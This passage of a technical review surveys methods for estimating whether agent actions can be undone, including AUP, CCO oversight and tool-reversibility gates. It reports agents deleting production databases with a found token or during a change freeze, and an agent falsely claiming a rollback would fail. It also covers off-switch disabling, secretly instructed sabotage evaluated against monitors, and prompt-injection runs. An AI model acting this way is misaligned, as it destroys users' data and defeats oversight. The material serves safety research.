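$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\, e^{-d(w,g)}\big]$$

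The program draws k at random, so some waypoints are one step away and others are much further. On the giant humanoid maze, this raised the success rate to 26.5 percent, compared with 0 using only single steps and 1.7 percent with k fixed at 50.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 95 simulated tasks, some of which gave the agent only images of 64 × 64 pixels. The largest maze takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. Of four methods trained on recordings of routes only 4 metres long, theirs was the only one that ever succeeded there. A method that splits the task into subgoals did better at handling objects from camera images. The team also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single actions, such as putting a banana on a plate, and then tested it on moving up to four objects in a row. Only their method and one other had any success on the two hardest tasks.

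The waypoints come from the recorded policy, so if that policy wandered, the distance includes some of its detours. Zheng and colleagues prove only that the new policy is at least as good as the recorded one, and their proof covers only the tabular case with recordings in which every action occurs in every state. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that the method makes stronger assumptions about the structure of the environment than ordinary value learning does, and that it can perform poorly if those assumptions are wrong.

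For reversibility, a more serious gap is that both sets of experiments measure success only on reachable goals, so an estimator that gave short distances to impossible goals could score just as well. The experiments show that these networks can find long routes back, but hardly test whether the networks recognise when no route exists. Until someone tests that, it is best to treat the distances as rankings. The policy that comes with them may be more useful, since a program can run it on a copy of the system after an action. If the policy gets back often enough, these runs give a lower bound on R₁ with a stated confidence.

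### Labelling a whole recording at once

A person can also label irreversible states for the network. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) shows how to do this with far fewer judgements than one per state. The paper calls a state irreversible if the agent can't get from it back to the usual starting conditions. If the agent can return from one state in a recording, it can also return from every earlier state by going through that one. Each recording therefore consists of a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, either of which may be empty. Once the labeller finds the first irreversible state, all the other labels follow.

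Binary search quickly finds the first irreversible state in a recording. The program requests a label for the middle state, then continues in the second half if that state is reversible and in the first half if it isn't. A recording of 1,000 states needs about 10 labels. In a simulated maze with trenches that the agent couldn't leave, 3,260 requested labels were enough to classify 200,000 states.

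However, a single wrong answer can make many labels wrong. Suppose a recording has 1,024 states and the first irreversible one is number 700. If the labeller wrongly calls state 512 irreversible, the search will end there and mark 188 reversible states as irreversible.

Xie and colleagues train a classifier on the labels. The agent receives a penalty for entering states that count as irreversible, and it asks for a manual reset when the classifier's estimated probability of a return is below 50%. Agents needed 80 resets in a task with a mug on a table and 124 in a task with a peg, or about one for every 25,000 steps. Agents using Leave no Trace or the precedence estimator, neither of which uses labels, needed far more.

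In principle, a classifier trained this way can give calibrated probabilities for states like those in its training data. In the maze, it was correct along the path to the goal but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places from which the agent could easily return. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it kept the agent from wandering, but for a reversibility estimator, marking those returnable places as irreversible is a false alarm.

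They also prove a limit on how much such errors can cost. If the classifier's error is at most δ in every state, the resulting policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and ε is a small extra penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 points. The formula reaches 100 when δ is only 0.005, so the guarantee is useful only for a classifier that is almost perfect everywhere.

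The labels also have the same weakness as the plain unreachability penalty, since a classifier trained on them can't learn that breaking a second vase makes things worse.

### Seeing the harm in order to learn it

All these methods need examples of irreversible actions, and every real example involves the harm they are meant to prevent. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and somebody has had to reset it. They add that their method treats all such events as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

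On the Turf board, too, the new agent ruined no grass because it had learned from the moves of a random walker that ruined a lot of it. In the maze, Xie and colleagues had the agent move at random once it estimated that it was stuck, so that it would see more irreversible states. It learned more slowly without these random moves. The convergence proof by Myers and colleagues requires recordings of every action in every state, including the deletion of every file.

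As an agent becomes more careful, it produces fewer examples of irreversible actions. If one action in 10,000 is irreversible, a classifier that always predicts "reversible" is right 99.99 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues keep old labelled data in the training set for each new version of the classifier, which at least preserves the examples the agent has already collected.

When an action is missing from the data, the estimate depends on the network's general tendencies or on a default. *Learning to Undo* needs a starting value for actions the agent has never tried. The best value was between 0 and 0.1 in the cliff task and between 0.8 and 0.9 in the taxi task. The researchers found these ranges by trying many settings, which on a real system would require letting the agent make mistakes.

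Playing recordings backwards would supply any number of return steps, but it would also teach the network that irreversible changes, such as a vase breaking, can be undone. *Learning State Representations via Retracing in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses reversed steps as extra training data for a model of the environment. It warns that irreversible steps can spoil the learning unless the program first identifies them, which is what a reversibility estimator does.

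Most of the experiments above took place in simulators or disposable copies, where an agent can do damage without consequences. But the network then learns only what is irreversible in the copy. On a test mail server with no real recipients, deleting a sent message restores everything the network can observe, so it will learn that sending an email is reversible.

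## Replacing reachability with a few auxiliary goals

Goal-conditioned networks are meant to estimate how reachable every state is from every other. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead tracks how well the agent could still pursue a few other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues that goals tend to depend on the same things. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean factory floor. An agent that stays able to achieve a few arbitrary goals may therefore also stay able to do what its designers wanted, even if they gave it the wrong reward.

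### The penalty

The designer picks n auxiliary goals, each of them a reward function. Q_i(s,a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent trains on

$$r_{AUP}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where r is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the total value of doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

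Krakovna and colleagues (2018) write the AUP penalty and relative reachability as two cases of one formula, a weighted sum of differences in value between the baseline state and the current state. AUP becomes relative reachability if there is one goal for every state, each goal gives a reward of 1 on the first arrival at its state, and only losses in value count. AUP needs less storage because it uses far fewer goals. For a world of 20 yes-or-no facts, five goals need about 5 million values for each available action, compared with over a trillion entries in a table of state pairs.

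AUP penalises gains as well as losses because Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the off-switch makes it better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

### What a few goals can reveal

Suppose an action leads from state x to state z, and let V_i be the highest value the agent can achieve for goal i from a given state. One thing it can do in z is go back to x and pursue the goal from there. If rewards are never negative and both measures use the same discount factor, V_i(z) is therefore at least R(z;x)·V_i(x), which gives

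$$R(z;x) \le \frac{V_i(z)}{V_i(x)}$$

Every auxiliary goal thus gives an upper bound on the reachability of the earlier state. If a goal was worth 20 before the action and is worth 5 after it, that reachability is at most 0.25. If the value hasn't changed, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule anything out. For example, breaking a vase doesn't change the value of a goal of standing by the door, so an agent with only this goal would receive no penalty for breaking it. A few goals can show that an action is hard to undo, but not that it is easy to undo, so their typical mistake is to miss an action that is hard to undo. The upper bound is no longer guaranteed when the goal values are learned.

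The penalty can also miss harm to other people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. An agent that permanently locks a colleague out of a shared folder may lose no options itself, so AUP may not penalize the lockout.

A third gap comes from comparing actions over a single step. Suppose the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the value of disabling the switch now and the value of doing nothing differ by only 1. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, staying on forever is worth 250 more than being off. They solve this with inaction rollouts, which require a model of the environment.

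Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small boards, including the Box board, with auxiliary goals that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 goals, but on the Box board five were enough to keep the box out of the corner. With simulated inaction and a perfect model, AUP behaved well on all five boards. Without the model, it failed on the board with the off-switch. Relative reachability failed on that board and on the one with the rescued vase. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains, so these tests show that a few random goals can be enough, but not that they work better than reachability.

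### Future tasks as goals

In the future-tasks method of 2020, Krakovna and colleagues use goals that each consist of reaching one particular state. The agent receives the extra reward

$$r_{aux}(s_T,s'_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\right]$$

F(i) is the probability of task i, which does not depend on the state, and N_i is the number of steps the best policy needs to complete the task. D is 1 if the current task is over and 1 − γ otherwise. Because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been from the baseline state s′.

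The experimenters sampled 10 tasks at a time instead of going through all states. They compared exact values with those from a small goal-conditioned network. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode. The last two boards are variants of Sokoban in which an agent must collect coins without getting boxes stuck.

| Board | No extra reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, network |
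|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

The network was the only version that could handle the largest board, where it prevented about two thirds of the side effects. The experimenters set β to the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90 percent of it with the network. A designer could choose β this way without a hidden safety score. However, the network learned from goals the agent had already encountered, so it had no direct training on options the agent had never seen.

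### The SafeLife experiment

These boards are tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks through the grid and creates or destroys cells, and a small disturbance can spread far. Agents trained only for reward did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

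Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The levels contain green cells that the task reward ignores. A hidden score measures how far the green cells end up from the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. With billions of states, the program could not learn values for goals that give each state its own random reward, so it created a single goal as follows:

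1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while the program records images of the level.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, learns to reduce each image to one number. This number becomes the auxiliary reward.
3. For a million steps, a second network learns the values Q for this reward. The program then stops updating it.
4. For another 3.9 million steps, a new agent trains on the actual task with the AUP penalty, while λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

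Raising λ slowly gives the agent time to learn the task first. If the penalty is too high, the agent stops moving. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
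| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The best result is on the only task for which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings, so the other three tasks are a fairer test. That result is also uncertain, because in a separate set of runs on the same task with the same default settings, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 27.8 percent. The two sets used different randomly generated levels, and the paper's data suggest that AUP's performance depends on the levels used.

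An agent with a much cruder penalty, which counts the cells that differ from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on the last two tasks in the table but also earned less reward. On those levels nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so this count is close to the hidden score. On levels where new cells appeared at random, this agent usually earned no reward. A SafeLife benchmark page hosted by Weights & Biases warns that such an agent may even destroy the generators to stop new cells from appearing.

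The agents were also tested on the eight levels they had trained on. One part of the experiment came closer to testing on new levels, because every training episode used a level the agent had not seen before. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but agents trained with AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalised agent in every AUP setting.

It isn't clear why the method works. If the penalty were approximating relative reachability, adding goals should improve the approximation. Turner and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight goals, and results were poor with more than two, the opposite of what had happened on the small boards. They suggest that a change which hurts one goal usually hurts many, so one goal can be enough. They also suspect that the penalty contains useful information about the task, because AUP learned faster than the unpenalised agent. When they replaced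 the autoencoder with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell by 48 percent on the task with random new cells but only slightly on the others. The choice of goal matters, and a designer without the hidden score would have trouble telling a good goal from a bad one.

The value network can also miss distant losses, because its discount factor of 0.97 makes a reward 100 steps away count for about 5 percent of an immediate one. The program also compared actions over a single step, without simulated inaction, which is the version that failed on the board with the off-switch.

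### Later tests

Independent replications of the SafeLife result are hard to find. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) used the same environment to test a different method. It trained one agent purely to avoid side effects and penalised a second agent for behaving differently from the first. The first agent could be trained on one task and reused on another, and the results were competitive with those of a direct side-effect penalty. The 100 test levels were not among the training levels, but the experimenters used them to pick the best version of each agent, which inflates the scores somewhat. More importantly, the first agent learned from SafeLife's own measure of side effects, which AUP is designed to work without.

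Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh compared side effects in SafeLife with other metrics for two kinds of trained agent and a random one. Side effects did not always rise or fall steadily with the other metrics, and the relationship depended on the metric and the agent. Inferring safety from an agent's other scores therefore requires care.

Newer methods still use AUP's basic comparison. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an agent estimates the value of its actions in imagined situations and compares them with the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues stopped recommending in 2020.

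### Scores instead of value functions

AUP requires learning a value function for each goal, and nobody knows in advance how large λ should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) addresses both practical problems with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO).

At each step, the main agent gives every candidate action a a usefulness score U(s,a). Several overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other programs that output a number, also score each action. The penalty is

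$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The program picks the action with the highest U − λ_tΔ. It then observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the average loss the user is willing to accept and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one loss. The rule comes from conformal decision theory, which requires no assumptions about how often dangerous situations arise or in what order.

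Overman and Bayati tested CCO on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures that tracks 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of about five available actions per step. Five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated the actions on one ethical dimension, such as honesty or fairness. The table gives averages over 10 runs of 100 steps.

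| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. The loosest target did not reduce reward in the first game, but in the second, even that target reduced it by about a fifth.

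The test was easier than a real deployment in one respect. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations for every action, and the baseline was the one with the fewest. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline had a loss of zero by definition, even when every option did harm. None of the overseers judged whether an action could be undone. An estimator of reversibility could serve as an overseer, since CCO can use any score, but these experiments didn't include one.

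To isolate the benefit of adjusting the weight, Overman and Bayati compared CCO with AUP with a fixed weight λ on a grid where the number of animals in the agent's way changed with the seasons. At nearly equal violation rates, CCO earned a reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. In an example run in winter, when animals were scarce, CCO relaxed the penalty and did more harm than AUP (55 versus 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because the agent explored more and each step put fewer animals at risk. The trade-off would be harder to defend if the harm were permanent.

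### What the guarantee allows

The proof of CCO's guarantee is short. Suppose there is a weight λ̄ above which the penalty always outweighs any gain in usefulness. Once λ_t reaches λ̄, the program takes only baseline actions, which cause no loss, so the weight can't rise further. It therefore never exceeds λ̄ + η, provided it starts no higher than that. Each update adds η(ℓ_t − α), so a limit on the weight is also a limit on the total loss. After steps 0 to t,

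$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\ell_k \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary, but it limits only the average loss. With α at 0.05, an agent that takes a million actions may cause 50,000 full losses, and deleting the only copy of a database counts as one of them.

Overman and Bayati also ran a coding test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 300 software problems, with secret instructions to insert a security hole into its most thorough solution about half the time. CCO accepted a sabotaged solution for 15 of the 300 problems, exactly meeting its 5 percent target. Claude solved 14.3 percent of the problems under CCO, compared with 12.0 percent when its least thorough solution was always chosen and 29.0 percent without oversight.

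The penalty is also weakest after a series of harmless steps. In the *Hero of Kendrickstone* runs with a 5 percent target, the weight peaked at 0.82 on average. From there, 164 consecutive harmless steps would reduce it to zero, and the overseers would then have no influence. If the agent's first chance to do something irreversible came at that point, the penalty would not discourage it.

Setting α to 0 doesn't solve this, because although the weight never falls, it still rises only after a loss. With a starting weight of 0, λ̄ = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the agent can cause eight full losses before it is restricted to the baseline action. Starting the weight at λ̄ would prevent these losses, but the agent would then only ever take the baseline action.

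The proof also requires the overseers to give every other action a set of scores at least slightly different from the baseline's. If they all rate a harmful action exactly like doing nothing, Δ is zero and no weight can block it. If their scores differ only slightly, λ̄ is very large. For example, an action that is 10 points more useful than the baseline, with a penalty Δ of 0.5, needs a weight of 20. Starting from zero with η at 0.1, the weight would need at least 200 full losses to reach 20.

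Somebody also has to observe the losses. Overman and Bayati prove that observing them up to D steps late adds at most D/(t+1) to the bound. This addition is small in the long run, but if a missing backup goes unnoticed for a month, D counts every action the agent took that month. The baseline action must also be safe, and doing nothing may be unsafe if the agent is halfway through moving a set of files.

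Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. A shield could do this monitoring by first removing every candidate action without a proven way back. CCO could then choose among the remaining actions, as long as they still include the baseline action.

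## Reversibility checks for language agents that use tools

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, published its own account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume (a virtual disk) that held the database.

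Railway's staff could reverse this deletion, but the customer could not. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard could restore it for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume that month, that such a deletion was permanent. Computing reported that PocketOS's backups were gone too, but according to Abdelwahab, they only looked unavailable, and Railway later recovered all the data. At the start of May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for API deletions as well, which made the same request reversible for customers.

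An agent can also misjudge whether its own action can be undone. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze on all changes. The agent then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

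### The context and the world

Relative reachability averages over a set of states, which nobody can write down for an agent with access to a company's files, databases, email and payments. The set would have to cover the contents of every file, every colleague's unsaved work, the balance of every account, and what each recipient of an email now knows. The agent sees only the small part of this that its tools return, and a call can affect things that it doesn't name. For example, a call on a Windows junction, a folder entry that points to another folder, can affect the files in that other folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported one such case.

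*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two layers. The epistemic state is the agent's context, meaning its instructions, reasoning and tool results so far. A program can always restore an earlier context by deleting the text added since. The world state is everything the agent's actions have changed outside the context, and a program can restore it only in part.

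Rewinding the context alone can make things worse, because it removes the agent's record of what it did. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. Nothing in its context mentions the payment, so it pays again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects so that it can restrict such retries.

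Agents repeat actions even when nothing has been rewound. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li in which leading models repeated a write in 56 to 74 percent of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Idempotency keys, unique labels that let a service recognise a repeated request, cut the rate from 28 to 4 percent where Li tested them.

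Without a list of states, practical checks rely on descriptions of actions. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a later action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. A person or a language model usually writes these descriptions, whereas ProbGuard learns its transition probabilities from recordings.

Three mechanisms use such descriptions at different moments. Suppose an agent is about to book a flight that it can cancel for a fee. A gate based on declared classes finds that the booking tool is labeled "compensable" and prompts the user for approval. A search for inverse actions looks for a cancellation tool and checks whether it would work for this booking. A compensation system lets the agent book the flight, stores the matching cancellation, and runs it if the hotel for the same trip is full.

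### Declaring a class for each tool

Waghmare and Sufi published Reversibility Classes in November 2026. Their system gives every tool call one of five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No change outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
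| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without a person |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must have permission to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. Under this scheme, the PocketOS deletion would be R3 because recovery required Railway's staff.

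The class can depend on a call's arguments. For example, a file-editing tool normally changes the file but has no effect when it only previews a change. Rules that check arguments have to describe a narrow safe form instead of looking for dangerous words, since even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that writes. The program treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4 unless a trusted annotation covers it.

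The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Of these, 333 are R0, 31 are R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3 and 115 are R4. The irreversible class, R4, therefore contains more than half of the tools that change anything.

These labels are drafts that the developers wrote with AI assistance. To check them, co-author Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Sufi was not an independent judge, having co-written the paper and seen the AI's suggestions, so these figures don't show which labels are right, but they do show that the definitions leave much room for disagreement.

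MCP has its own annotations, which let a tool's maker mark it as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. The protocol's specification warns users not to trust these annotations unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the annotations of 481 tools into their own classes and found 118 differences from the registry. The annotations gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33.

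Most of the tools on which the registry and the annotations agree are read-only. The annotations give the same class as the registry for 83 (47 percent) of the 178 compared tools that the registry places in R1 to R4. One reason is that MCP has no annotation for compensation, so none of the 13 tools in R2 could match. The most worrying cases are ten tools that the registry classifies as irreversible but the annotations mark as read-only. If the registry is right, a gate that relied on the annotations would allow all ten without confirmation.

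### Replaying old recordings

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the data the agent read contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of those 47 the researchers could identify the call that carried it out.

| Rule for asking the user | Harmful calls caught, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
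|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Simple read/write distinction | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits counted as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

Once an agent has read data, the session guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. A web request counts because its URL can contain stolen text. The guard accounts for all 11 additional catches. Without it, the five classes performed almost identically to a rule that distinguishes only reads from writes, presumably because few writes in these benchmarks qualified as R1.

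The number of requests is also a problem. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. The researchers simulated saving copies of files, which would have moved 15 of the 59 recorded file additions down to R1 but removed only one request from the harmless runs.

### When somebody else has changed the data

A declared undo is useful only if it works, so Waghmare and Sufi tested several. In the simplest test, an agent edits a text file, and sometimes a colleague edits it afterwards. The table shows the results of three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four test files.

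| Situation | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | No undo, colleague's edit kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Colleague's edit lost | No undo, colleague's edit kept | No undo, colleague's edit kept |

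Restoring the saved copy recovered the original file every time, but it erased any later edits. A proof of undo has to rule out this loss. The edits in these experiments came one after another, so the case where a colleague saves a change during an undo remains untested.

A worse mistake occurred with Git, the program most developers use to track versions. A commit saves a snapshot of a project, and the documented undo removes the latest commit from the branch. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the undo removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A simple check that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

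The same undo also failed in a rarer case, when the agent's commit completed a merge of two branches. Git deletes its record of the pending merge when the merge is committed, and undoing the commit restored the branch and the files but not that record. The registry lists committing as R1, so its label needs an exception.

An agent created a table in the database program SQLite and then undid this by deleting the table. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. This residue is probably harmless and fits the registry's label of R2. But if a colleague had added a row before the agent deleted the table, the deletion erased that row too, and the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

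Another SQLite tool commits each row change before it returns, so the database's rollback command had nothing to undo. A more careful undo did work, restoring the old value only if the row still held the agent's value, so that it did not overwrite a colleague's later change.

Even a tool that closes a browser tab can't be assigned a reversibility class by name alone, because whether unsaved text can be recovered depends on the browser and the page. When the tab was reopened, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

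### Searching for an inverse before the call

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that looks for a way to undo each state-changing tool call before it runs. A human curator first describes the tools of a domain, such as an airline's booking system, by assigning relations from five tiers. A number w between 0 and 1 represents the curator's confidence in the description.

| Tier | What the curator declares | Score |
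|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| T2 | An undo works under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| T5 | The tool has an effect outside the system | 0 |

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls. It then goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for a declared undo for each. If it finds a complete sequence π of undo steps, the score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

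$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

POLAR refuses the call if there is no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a compensation with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, but with a loss of 0.15 it scores 0.765 and fails.

The score is the value of the weakest step, not a probability of recovery. If three undo steps each work 90 percent of the time, independently, all three work only 73 percent of the time, but the score is still 0.9. The 979 sequences that POLAR approved in one set of runs had only four different scores, all taken directly from the curator's numbers.

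The choice of threshold matters most for the airline. In a separate set of logged decisions for which POLAR had found at least one candidate undo, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 would have increased the share of airline decisions let through from 37 percent to 100 percent.

POLAR also does much less than STRIPS planners, which compute the state after an action and search from there. It checks an undo's conditions in the state before the action. Suppose an account holds $100, an order costs $90, and cancelling it costs $20. The account has enough for the cancellation fee before the order but not after it, so a check made beforehand would approve an order that the agent can't undo. Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequences as hypotheses that a person can inspect, and they did not test whether the sequences work. They also note that if the curator forgets to declare an irreversible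 effect, POLAR may approve a call it should refuse.

They tested POLAR on simulated customer-service conversations in three domains. The table shows the average reward without and with POLAR. Each figure is based on 150 attempted runs.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
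| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

Reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The four weaker models gained on the airline tasks, while the two strongest lost reward in every domain, except for gpt-oss-120B in telecom. In retail, POLAR refused returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system. Customers who request a return want that effect, so these refusals probably explain much of the loss.

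It is doubtful that the search for an undo caused the gains. The airline's description contains no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR restricted to tier T1 refuses almost every change. This restricted version raised Qwen3 8B's airline reward by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in a comparable run. Kang and colleagues conclude that they have not shown any benefit beyond cautious refusal. Refusals may help a weak agent because many of the changes it attempts are wrong.

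Neither Kang and colleagues nor Waghmare and Sufi measured whether their checks prevented any harm. The logs of POLAR's 1,745 refusals don't record which calls would have been harmful. Replaying old recordings shows where a gate would have paused the agent to prompt the user, but not how the user would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

### Compensating after the call

Database researchers have used compensation since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long transaction made up of smaller steps, each with its own compensating step. Chang and Geng adapted the idea to language agents in *SagaLLM* (2025). Their system works as follows:

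1. While it builds the workflow, it creates a compensating action for each step, using logic that a language model generates.
2. It runs the steps and logs what happened, and a separate check validates the log.
3. If a step fails, it runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

The system also records which steps depend on which others, and under what condition. Suppose an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and a taxi to the hotel. If the hotel cancels, the taxi is useless but the agent can still use the flight. The recorded dependencies let the system identify which bookings to cancel. It also keeps the log separate from the agents' prompts and reasoning, because language models tend to lose details over a long task, such as the booking number needed for a cancellation.

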